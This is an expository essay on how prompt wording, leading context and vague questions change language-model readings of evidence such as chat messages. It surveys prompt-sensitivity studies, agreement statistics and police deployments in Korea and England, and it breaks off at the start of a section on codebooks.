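# Prompt wording and background context in language-model analysis of evidence

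## What the model is given and what reliable analysis means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text in reply. Investigators, doctors and researchers use these models to go through chat logs, bank records, witness statements, scans and other material that few people have time to read in full. The model's answer depends on the whole prompt, which is everything it receives for one analysis: the instructions, question, background and evidence. If an analyst rephrases the question, adds a fact about the suspect or hints at the expected answer, the conclusion may change even though the evidence has not. Sometimes the conclusion should change, but it is difficult to know when.

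In a hypothetical example, the police suspect a group of selling drugs and find the message "two white shirts, same place" on one member's phone. An analyst asks a model whether the sender is arranging a drug sale.

With no background at all, the message could concern laundry, a uniform order or clothes for a wedding, and the sensible answer is that these five words do not settle the matter. Now the analyst adds a glossary, compiled from the group's other messages, in which "white" means cocaine and "shirt" means a one-gram packet. The message now reads as an order for two grams at the usual spot, and if the glossary is sound, the model ought to change its answer. Suppose instead that the analyst leaves out the glossary and adds the note "the suspect is a dealer". The note has no bearing on what "shirt" means. It does make a drug order somewhat more likely, but dealers also buy shirts, and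 if the police call the man a dealer partly because of messages like this one, the note only feeds their suspicion back to them. A model may still answer "drug sale" to both prompts, in the same assured tone. (How far each fact should move the reading is a matter of likelihood ratios: how much more probable the message is if the sender is arranging a sale than if he is not.)

### How a prompt becomes an answer

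A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the tokens so far it computes a score $z$ for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again:

$$P(w \mid \text{all text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate token, the sum runs over all candidates $v$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice as a weighted random draw. A higher temperature spreads the draw more widely, and at zero the program should take the most likely token. Each probability is conditioned on "all text so far". The words "the suspect is a dealer" therefore go into the same computation as "two white shirts", with no separate earlier step that interprets the message without the background.

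The usual design also lacks a boundary between instructions and material. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out that a conventional model represents a given token by the same list of numbers whether it appears in an instruction or in a document for analysis. The model has to infer the token's role from context. Special markers, or sentences in the prompt that explain which part is which, help with this, but only partly.

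Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, measured how often models mistake a user's remark for part of a pasted text. They gave 20 models 300 editing tasks, each with a pasted text and, on the line below, a casual remark by the user. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. In one case, the user remarked "I barely slept last night", and the model's edit of a technical question mentioned the writer's sleepless night. Putting a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the rate for any model. Putting explicit markers around the pasted text lowered it from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. When the prompt also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers, the rate fell to zero for both, but not for some smaller models.

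These were editing tasks, so they show models failing to separate a user's remark from pasted text, not drawing wrong conclusions about evidence. But an analyst who pastes a chat log and types a remark underneath it creates the same kind of prompt. The models failed most often when the remark suited the pasted text. Claude Opus 4.8 treated 56.0% of those remarks as part of the text, and GPT-5.6-sol did so with 65.3%.

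An analyst who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers, and *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that this happens even with settings meant to prevent it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, which can slightly alter the arithmetic, and they may replace the model behind a name without announcing it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities hardly vary from run to run when they are near 0 or 1 but vary noticeably when they are between 0.2 and 0.8.

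An ambiguous message would probably fall in that middle range. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, and the program samples its answer from those probabilities, about four runs in ten will clear the sender. Someone who sees only one run can't tell how close the two probabilities were.

### The parts of a prompt

It helps to separate what goes into a prompt by the work it does.

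| Part | What it is | In the shirt case |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | Phrasing, order and formatting that can change without changing what the prompt asks or tells | "Does the sender arrange a drug sale in this message?" or "In this message, does the sender arrange a drug sale?" |
| Task knowledge | General information that the task calls for: category definitions, rules, theory, worked examples | What counts as arranging a sale; drug slang in common use |
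| Case background | Facts about this particular case from outside the item | The group's own glossary; where the two men met last week |
| Leading content | Words that state or imply the expected answer | "Confirm that this is a drug order" |
| Evidence | The material under analysis | "two white shirts, same place" |

These categories overlap in places. A published dictionary of drug slang is task knowledge because it would be useful in any drug investigation. A glossary of the group's own slang serves a similar purpose, but someone had to work it out from this investigation and may have made mistakes, so it belongs with the case background. "The suspect is a dealer" has the form of case background, but it comes close to leading the model when placed next to a question about drug sales. A prompt with neither glossary nor context is underspecified because it lacks information that the answer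 depends on.

The table also defines equivalent prompts as prompts that differ only in surface wording. Adding the glossary does not produce an equivalent prompt, and a model that gave the same answer with and without it would be failing to use information it needed.

### Accuracy, consistency and confidence

People call an analysis reliable when they mean any of three things, and a model can have one without the others.

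Accuracy is agreement with the facts, and consistency is getting the same answer from equivalent prompts. A model that answers "drug sale" to every message, however the analyst phrases the question, is perfectly consistent but wrong about every message that is really about a shirt. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a paper on training models to give the same answer across wordings, warns of this kind of collapse and therefore scores correctness as well as agreement. Inconsistency is harder to spot because two wordings can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each gives the right answer for 80 of 100 messages but they fail on entirely different messages, the verdict on 40 messages depends on which wording the analyst used.

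Reliable analysis also requires confidence that fits the evidence. Suppose the model is given only the bare message and reports 95% confidence that it refers to a drug sale, and the sender later confesses. The answer was correct, but the 95% was unjustified because the five words could not support it. If a model's stated confidence is sound, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. This cannot be checked on a single message. Getting the same answer to ten phrasings of the question would show that the model is consistent, but it would not justify more confidence, because the evidence is still the same five words.

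Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, a study of language models in the policing of England and Wales, likewise distinguish reliability from repeatability. They argue that because the same input can produce different outputs, anyone who vouches for a tool needs statistics rather than one successful rerun. They also separate consistent performance by the tool from consistent use of it. Two officers with the same phone log may write quite different prompts and so get different results, even if the model performs consistently. Accuracy is also hard to assess in this setting because often nobody knows the right answer. A summary of an unrecorded interview, for example, can only be compared with what the participants remember.

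### Measuring how answers change

When the right answers are known, simple counts can show how added context affects a model's accuracy. Suppose a model must sort 100 innocent messages into four categories, namely drug sale, clothing, meals and travel. With a plain prompt, it sorts 80 correctly. The analyst then adds "the suspect is a dealer" to each prompt, and 12 of those 80 become wrong. The harmful flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the change, which here is 12 out of 80, or 15%. If 9 of the 12 moved to "drug sale", those 9 are context-aligned errors, meaning that they match the answer the added note suggested. The other 3 moved to a different wrong category.

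Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) define both quantities this way in *MC-CXR*, a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, though they call the first a switch-to-wrong rate. They express context-aligned errors as a share of the flips, which is 9 out of 12, or 75%, in the example. A high share suggests that the context is pulling the model toward the hinted answer, while a low share suggests general instability. The distinction requires more than two possible answers, and *MC-CXR* offers twelve labels. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every flip away from the truth will look aligned with the hint.

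Another weakness of the harmful flip rate is that it counts only items the model initially got right. Of the 240 X-ray cases, the best of the ten models identified the finding from the image alone in 35.8%, or about 86 cases. The weakest did so in 8.3%, so its flip rate is based on only 20 cases. A comparison of two models may therefore use different sets of items, of very unequal size. Some answers would also have flipped if the analyst had sent the original prompt again.

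Agreement between prompts needs no right answers at all. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several human raters, serves here if each wording counts as one rater. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) applies it in the same spirit to repeated runs of a model. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item and $P_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each label occurs. A kappa of 1 is complete agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

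In an example with ten messages and three prompt wordings, all three wordings produce the same label on eight messages, "drug sale" for four and "innocent" for four. The other two messages split two to one, one in favor of "drug sale" and the other in favor of "innocent", so only one of the three pairs of wordings agrees on each. The average pairwise agreement, $\bar{P}$, is therefore (8 + 2/3)/10, or 0.87. Because each label makes up half of the answers, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.73.

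If the eight unanimous messages are all labelled "innocent" and each of the two splits has a single "drug sale" label, raw agreement is still 0.87. But "innocent" now makes up 28 of the 30 answers, so chance agreement rises to 0.88 and kappa drops to about −0.07, which means agreement is slightly worse than chance. *Flip-Flop Consistency* leaves out kappa because of this sensitivity to lopsided labels and uses raw agreement, which has the opposite flaw of giving a high score to a model that always gives the same label.

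Kappa can still be moderate or high when a label is rare. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three judges sorted the faults in 249 failed programs. For two faults marked in under 5% of judgments, kappa was 0.55 and 0.88. An investigator looking for a few incriminating messages among thousands of ordinary ones is also working with a rare label, and should want to see raw agreement, kappa and the frequency of each label together.

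### Present use in investigations

The shirt message is invented, but prosecutors in Seoul have handled a similar real case. In May 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Awards Special Performance Prize to Investigation Team* described how the Seoul Eastern District office pursued three people accused of stealing a company's source code and passing it to a competitor. The suspects had exchanged more than a million messages over two years on KakaoTalk, a chat service. Keyword searches were of limited use, partly because nobody had written anything as plain as "let's copy it". The team had an AI system analyse the code that had reached the competitor and then pull suspicious conversations out of the messages. In one, the writer remarked that the program looked so similar to the competitor's that they wondered about at least changing the colours.

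On its own, an honest developer who noticed an awkward resemblance might write the same thing. Knowing what was in the code gives the remark its weight, much as the glossary does for the shirts. The investigators say the method found key evidence that the police had missed. Its error rate is unknown, since the newspaper does not name the model or report how many harmless conversations the system flagged, and an award does not measure accuracy.

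Other Korean bodies are working on the same problem. BizHankook's *Prosecution to Introduce Generative AI for Digital Evidence Analysis* describes a trial project at the Supreme Prosecutors' Office to classify and summarise the contents of phones and computers with language models. The project is due to finish in January 2027. Jung (2026) reports in *Inside AI-powered fight against digital sex crimes* that a national centre is developing a way to detect child grooming from the context of a conversation, since the language itself may look harmless.

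However, some AI systems used in investigations work mainly with records rather than messages. One is the system that the Korean police began to deploy on 31 August 2026. According to Financial News' *AI analyzes massive investigation records* (2026), it converts bank, telecom and card data from different institutions into a common format, maps the links between them and drafts reports. MLex's *South Korean police deploy AI system to analyze investigative data* (2026) summarises the official statement in similar terms. Findings on how language models respond to phrasing may have little relevance to such a system, except perhaps when it drafts reports.

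They bear much more directly on KICS-AI, the police's text-generating assistant, which runs on LG's EXAONE model. Financial News' *Police Introduce Investigation Support AI Nationwide* (2025) reports that it opened to police stations across the country in November 2025. *Meet my new partner AI* reports that roughly 36,000 investigators can use it for tasks that include summarising witness statements. 김 (2026) explains in a Korean newspaper report, *8시간 걸리던 계좌분석 9분 만에 끝… 수사현장 들어온 AI*, that the police also plan to have investigation-support AI suggest interview questions. A model's interpretation of a case would then start to influence what evidence is gathered next.

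The government-funded centre PoliceAI opened in England and Wales in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). Calder and colleagues give the fullest account of what could go wrong when police there use language models. They list 15 tasks that police could give to the models within five years, including summarising intelligence, translating interviews, drafting witness statements, finding passages in which witnesses corroborate one another and filling in risk assessments. They also identify 17 risks. Seven concern the output, such as omissions, inventions and bias; three the input, including the design of prompts; two the difficulty of evaluation; and five the engineering around the tool, such as unrecorded versions or one tool feeding another. For each risk, they ask whether it could make a case go forward that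 should stop, or stop one that should go forward.

Most of the 42 examples are hypothetical scenarios with no frequencies attached, but a few describe real events. During a trial by the Hertfordshire police, a tool that drafts witness statements added that a woman was "of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. In the West Midlands, the intelligence supporting a ban on visiting fans included a false item about a football match. The item came from Microsoft's Copilot, but the chief constable had understood that it came from a Google search.

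Several of the scenarios are closely related to the shirt message. A summarising tool unfamiliar with local slang might drop or garble a reference to illegal goods. A prompt with poor context might lead a model to omit information at the intelligence stage, or to introduce errors. If the police keep no record of who wrote the prompts and how, a court may ask whether a generated statement contains the witness's version of events or the officer's. Calder and colleagues count sensitivity to prompt design among the fundamental risks, which better technology may reduce but will not eliminate. A common precaution is to write the prompt in advance and give every officer the same one. This removes the variation between officers, but any fault in the shared wording affects every case.

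## Wording the question

When a model gives an odd answer to "Is this message suspicious?", the wording may be at fault in either of two ways. The model might have answered an equivalent question, such as "Does this message look suspicious?", differently. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, calls this prompt sensitivity. Or the question may be too vague to have a single right answer, because the analyst never said what the message might be suspected of. The review calls this specification fragility. An analyst can detect prompt sensitivity by trying several equivalent wordings, but a vague question needs a different remedy because all of those wordings will be equally vague.

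### Equivalent wordings that get different answers

The first large measurements of prompt sensitivity date from 2023 and 2024. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, collects the largest figures. Sclar and colleagues changed only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues ran 6.5 million test items across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that rephrasing the instructions could change which model scored higher. Cao and colleagues reported a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9.4% with the worst one. That model was no less sensitive to wording than the 7-billion-parameter version.

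These figures compare the best and worst wordings, and that gap can only grow as researchers try more wordings. Someone who writes one ordinary prompt needs to know how often an ordinary rewording would change the answer. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested this on 34 models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks (standard test sets). On average, a model's answer varied with the wording on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, though their ranking hardly changed.

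Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, but among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent. Six of the 34 models probably explain this. They averaged about 24%, with nearly identical scores on every benchmark, which is roughly what a program would get by always picking the same option, making it consistent but inaccurate.

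Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had models answer in their own words instead of choosing from multiple-choice options. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rephrase questions from two benchmarks of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, several times each. They kept only paraphrases that had less than 80% word overlap with the original and passed two automatic checks that the meaning had not changed. Thirteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, answered the questions at settings meant to remove random variation.

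Faghih and colleagues report three measures besides the usual accuracy on the original wording. Suppose a model reads ten messages, each under three wordings. It gets six messages right under all three wordings, two under exactly two, one under only one, and one under none.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | Share of items the model gets right under every wording | 6 of 10, or 60% |
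| Average accuracy | Share of right answers over all items and wordings | 23 of 30, or 77% |
| Best-case accuracy | Share of items the model gets right under at least one wording | 9 of 10, or 90% |

GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study on most of the tests, had these results (in percent):

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 |
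| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 |

Average accuracy barely changes when questions are paraphrased, partly because gains and losses cancel out. The clearest example is Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was the same on the original wordings as by majority vote across the paraphrases, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions. In the worst case, 47% of the question sets contained conflicting answers.

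The harmful flip rate depends heavily on what counts as a flip. Of the GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in their original form, it got most of the rewordings wrong for 1.9%, but the wordings did not all get the same verdict for 25.9%. An analyst who sends five wordings and takes the majority answer therefore faces a much smaller risk than one who needs a correct answer to every wording.

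Strict accuracy needs careful interpretation because it cannot rise as researchers add wordings, and a single faulty paraphrase can spoil a whole set. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. With about eight paraphrases per question, roughly half of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase if the other 7.6% were faulty and evenly spread. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter filters, which raised agreement to about 97.7% and would leave at most one set in six with a bad paraphrase. Under the filter that added GPT-5 as a judge, GPT-4.1's original answer differed from the majority on 2.0% of questions, down from 3.1%, but the gap between best-case and strict accuracy remained large. Bad paraphrases therefore account for some of the instability, but not most of it.

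Best-case accuracy is less useful to an investigator. Faghih and colleagues treat it as a sign of knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve, because a lucky guess at an obscure name or number is unlikely. This reasoning doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, where a coin tossed once for each of nine wordings would give the right answer at least once 99.8% of the time.

They also tried having a model rephrase the question for itself before answering, and they present this as a simple improvement. On SimpleQA, it raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but for several models the share of wrong answers rose much more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. That may be acceptable in a quiz, but in an investigation it would mean many more confident errors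 and only a few more correct readings.

#### Why a small change can matter

The formula for choosing a token gives some idea of why individual answers flip while averages stay put. If the only candidates are "yes" and "no" and the temperature is 1, the probability of "yes" depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

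Suppose a new wording lowers this difference by 0.3. If "yes" was ahead by 4, its probability drops from 98.2% to 97.6%, and it is still the most likely answer. If "yes" was ahead by only 0.1, its probability drops from 52% to 45%, and the most likely answer becomes "no". If ambiguous messages produce near-even probabilities more often than quiz questions do, the benchmark figures understate the problem for investigators. The benchmarks contain no ambiguous messages, so they can't be used to test this.

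#### Two studies with stronger claims than data

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark. Alkaeed gave each model the questions as written, then with medical terms replaced by synonyms, and then with the sentences restructured. Alkaeed warns in the abstract that slight rephrasing can change clinical advice, but the reported drop in accuracy is small, from 98–99% to 94–95%. Even these figures seem to be response rates, which Alkaeed defines as the share of valid responses. Other scores measure how closely a reply resembles a reference text, and Alkaeed concedes that they can miss a negation or the stage of a disease.

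Some of the substitutions were also not equivalent. One example replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to a patient's body, with "stethoscope". The paper shows one case in which a model changed its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs after a rewording. Such a change would be serious in a clinic, but a single case can't establish how often it happens.

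In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways. Qwen-plus answered the originals and the rewrites, 132,000 prompts in all, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. But only two of the ten rewrites were plain paraphrases. The others changed the style, introduced typing errors, made the request vaguer or added irrelevant text, so the spread in scores reflects the effects of noise and vagueness as well as sensitivity to wording.

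The grading probably added to it. The instructions required Grok-4-fast to use the entire scale and to give different scores to answers that differed only subtly, so two equally good answers would rarely get the same score.

Xie and colleagues found that instructions that the judge scored higher on average also had smaller spreads (standard deviations) in their scores, which they call a scaling law. Some of this relation is arithmetic, since one bad answer among eleven both lowers the average and widens the spread. More usefully, they found that stable prompts used the field's technical terms and gave explicit directions about what to do. When they had a program add both to a prompt, the spread fell by 40% for programming tasks and the average rose from 77 to 83. For health questions, the spread halved but the average fell from 83.5 to 81.5. For creative writing, the average fell from 79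 to 73.

Many of these revisions changed the task. In one example, "write a Python function to sort a list" became a request for a particular sorting method. The answers agreed more because the revised question allowed fewer possible answers. This is a good reason to write precise questions, but it doesn't show how wording affects the answers to equivalent questions.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the grading

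Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that grading methods caused much of the variation that earlier researchers had blamed on the models. They criticise two common methods. One searches the reply for an answer in a fixed format, and marks a correct reply as wrong if the model puts it another way. The other, log-likelihood scoring, ignores the written reply and counts the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. These probabilities depend partly on whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers and on how the model tends to begin a sentence. On one science test, changing the labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four models.

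Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on the science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the language model judged the replies, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The two methods gave similar results on a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional grader already recognised equivalent expressions.

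*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports part of this. It scores each answer option in several phrasings and uses the best one, which narrowed the gaps it studied by 1.5 to 2.5 points on science tests.

The explanation probably accounts for much of the extreme early gaps, although Hua and colleagues ran new tests instead of regrading the old ones. It also partly applies to the results of Lunardi and colleagues, who took the single most probable token as the answer. Some of their weaker models may have failed to follow the answer format. The explanation is less convincing for their best models, which scored well above 80% under the same grading.

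This flaw does not affect the results of Faghih and colleagues. Their models gave free-form answers, the graders treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number, and at least three of four judge models had to agree on the verdict for factual questions. The study by Xie and colleagues may have a different flaw, because its judge was instructed to find differences.

The human grading in *Flaw or Artifact?* also counts against the stronger form of the argument. Annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, and only 52% did on a benchmark of graduate-level science. Roughly one question in four was therefore answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, although Hua and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

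Even the highest figure, 88% on SimpleQA, probably reflects mostly agreement on wrong answers. The model in that test, GPT-4.1-mini, answered only 15.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the tests by Faghih and colleagues.

The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues mostly measured how average accuracy changes when the instructions around a question change. Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself and tracked individual answers. Average accuracy can stay steady even when individual answers change, and an investigator interpreting a single message cares about the individual answer.

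#### Newer models

Few tests cover the models on sale in late 2026, and their results are mixed. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how novel it is. Across six wordings of the request, the average score ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of this variation is chance, since there were only ten replies per wording. The test also can't show whether wording affects accuracy, because an invented creature has no correct description.

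By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 reworded dilemmas about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object, and found no statistically reliable shift in their choices. But this result is about overall rates, which can stay the same when individual choices flip in opposite directions.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably make it more consistent across different wordings of a question. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent on average. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's actions against a written instruction. It found that reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent under paraphrase but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent.

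Sadrieh's experiments suggest that no single wording is best for every item. In four models, 54% of the variability on individual items came from particular combinations of phrasing and item, and on some tasks the share was over 70%. The wording that does best on a trial set may therefore be the wrong one for the next message.

### Unclear questions with several right answers

The question "Is this message suspicious?" leaves several details unspecified, and an analyst may not notice because the model's answer sounds complete. The table specifies them one at a time.

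| Wording | What is still open |
|---|---|
| Is this message suspicious? | Suspicious of what? It could be theft, an affair or a drug sale |
| Does this message concern drugs? | An order, a refusal and a joke can all concern drugs |
| Is the sender trying to buy or sell an illegal drug? | In whose view? A detective who has the group's glossary will read the message differently from a stranger |
| Judging only by the message and the glossary, is the sender trying to buy or sell an illegal drug? | How probable must this be before the answer is "yes"? |
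| Judging only by the message and the glossary, is it more likely than not that the sender is trying to buy or sell an illegal drug? | Does "no" mean that the message is innocent, or that there is too little to go on? |

Two careful readers could agree about the message and still give opposite answers to the question in the first row, if one considers whether the message deserves a second look and the other considers whether it would stand up in court.

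In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) offer a formal test for such rewrites. The answer to their example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?", is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A valid clarification must have exactly one answer, which must also be a right answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer but fails because it asks about a different character. Two clarifications with the same answer count as the same reading, even if their wording differs.

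"Is the sender a dealer?" would fail for the same reason as the Mowgli question. It is clearer than "Is this message suspicious?", but it is about the person instead of the message. A quick rewrite can easily turn a vague question into a precise but unintended one.

Tang and colleagues also distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the ambiguity that a given model can recognise. If $\mathcal{W}(x)$ is the set of all right answers to question $x$, and $\mathcal{M}(x)$ the set of those that the model can actually produce, then

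$$\mathcal{M}(x) \subseteq \mathcal{W}(x)$$

and the model faces an ambiguous question only if $\mathcal{M}(x)$ has more than one member. A model that knows only the 2016 film has no reason to ask which film the user means. Similarly, a model that has never met "white" as a word for cocaine may see nothing unclear about two white shirts. Even the most capable model in their tests could produce far fewer answers, on average, than the questions allowed.

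One method for listing the plausible answers to a question starts by asking the model for all of them several times. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question repeatedly. The answer stays on the list only if the model keeps giving it. This method gave the best results in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. An analyst can do something similar by hand, asking for every plausible reading of a message before asking which one is right. The list will still omit any reading that the model cannot generate.

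#### Whether models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether language models ask what a vague question means, as a human assistant often would. They used ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind those of late 2026. They took 1,000 questions from a dataset, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. In one test they asked each model whether the question was ambiguous, and in another they gave it only the question to see how it responded.

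Most models recognised ambiguous questions when asked directly, often in 60–80% of cases, but when given only the question, they almost always answered it. Claude models asked for clarification most often, though they did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer, although the passages did not reveal what the user had meant.

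Su and Cardie conclude that models know about the ambiguity but don't show it. "Know" may be too generous, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, especially without the passages, and a model that called everything ambiguous would get a perfect score on the ambiguous questions. GPT-4 erred the other way and recognised at most 27% of the ambiguous questions. The finding that models don't show the ambiguity is firmer and matters more to an analyst. A model's failure to ask a question is no evidence that the prompt was clear, and attaching a long case file may make the model even less likely to ask.

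The test questions also differ from the ones investigators ask. Most are ambiguous because they leave out a year, place or version, which one extra fact can settle. When an investigator asks whether something is "suspicious", someone has to decide what to look for and how sure to be, and the model cannot look up that decision.

#### Knowing what to ask for

Better-informed questions can produce fuller answers even if the user supplies no new facts. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, showed this for questions about breast and prostate cancer screening. They wrote prompts at three levels of knowledge. For the benefit of a test, for instance, they asked for the advantage in the least informed prompt, a probability in the middle one and, in the best informed one, an absolute effect, meaning the actual difference in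 how many people are harmed or helped. They sent each of the 36 prompts 20 times to each of three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large), 2,160 prompts in all.

Raters scored each reply on two checklists without knowing which prompt had produced it. The checklists measure how well a reply meets standards for health information, such as giving numbers for benefits and harms, describing the quality of the evidence and explaining what a positive result means. They do not measure whether the model diagnosed anyone correctly or whether a patient understood the reply.

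Better-informed prompts produced answers that scored higher on both checklists. The effect was much stronger on the narrower checklist, which Rebitschek and colleagues had built around the same kinds of information that the prompts requested. This is partly circular, since a prompt that asks for absolute effects will tend to get them. But the effect also appeared on the broader checklist, which other researchers had already validated. Even with the best prompts, GPT-3.5 and Gemini met less than half of the requirements.

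In a second experiment, 300 members of the public wrote their own prompts, usually about seven words long. Half of them had received a short reminder to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. Without the reminder, replies earned 17% of the possible points on one checklist and 13% on the other. Participants who had received it got modestly better replies, but these were still poor.

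Nobody in this experiment was interpreting evidence, so its findings apply to investigators only by analogy. Still, "Is this suspicious?" resembles the least informed prompts. An investigator who asks only this has not requested the possible interpretations, what supports them or how certain they are, so the model may leave all of this out.

### Writing an answerable question

The analyst should first write down the hypotheses, including at least one innocent one. "Which drug is the sender ordering?" would already assume the answer. For the shirt message, a prompt might read:

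> Judge only by the message and the glossary below. Which reading is most probable?
> A. The sender is trying to buy or sell an illegal drug.
> B. The sender is writing about actual clothes.
> C. The sender means something else. Say what.
> D. Cannot tell. Choose this unless one reading is at least 80% probable.
> Quote the words that support your answer.

The prompt should offer separate options for a reading the analyst did not think of (C) and for material that does not settle the matter (D). If it offers only "drug sale" and "clothes", the model has to label a message about football tickets as one or the other.

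The 80% in option D sets how sure the model must be before it commits to a reading. It does not settle what the police should do with the message. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If missing a real drug order costs $L_m$ and checking an innocent message costs $L_c$, then checking is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of a drug order satisfies

$$p > \frac{L_c}{L_c + L_m}$$

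If missing an order is 19 times as bad as making a wasted check, an officer should look at any message with more than a 5% probability of being an order, but nobody should be charged on that basis. A message with a 30% probability is worth reading again but is far from proof, and calling it "suspicious" doesn't distinguish between those two standards. It is safer to have the model report its reading and apply the threshold for action separately. Any percentage the model gives would first have to be checked against messages whose meaning is known.

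*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study in which models classify the stated purposes of grants, inserts the same category rules, word for word, into several differently phrased prompts. Some of the prompts explicitly tell the model that "unclear" is a legitimate answer when the text does not settle the matter. This lets the phrasing vary without changing the categories or the permitted answers. According to a summary in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Çelebi and Penczynski advise researchers using category rules of this kind to focus on the information in the rules rather than on the technology that applies them.

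Wording affects the answer even when the model is allowed to say "cannot tell". In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-3.5 declined to answer 54% of the SimpleQA questions in their original form and 65% of the paraphrases. For GPT-4o, the figures were 56% and 64%. Some messages that a model leaves undecided under one wording will therefore get a definite reading under another, and the analyst should treat those as undecided too.

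## Explaining the categories and the field to the model

The prompt for the shirt message asks whether the sender is trying to buy or sell an illegal drug, but it doesn't explain whether to count a sender who offers a gram as a gift, turns down an offer or asks what someone paid last week. Researchers who sort texts by hand use a codebook, which defines each category, gives rules for doubtful cases and often includes worked examples. Its contents are task knowledge because they stay the same whoever the suspect is. Adding them to the prompt greatly improves some analyses but barely helps others, and some models' answers follow the everyday meaning of a category's name even when the prompt defines it differently.

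### An experiment with three codebooks

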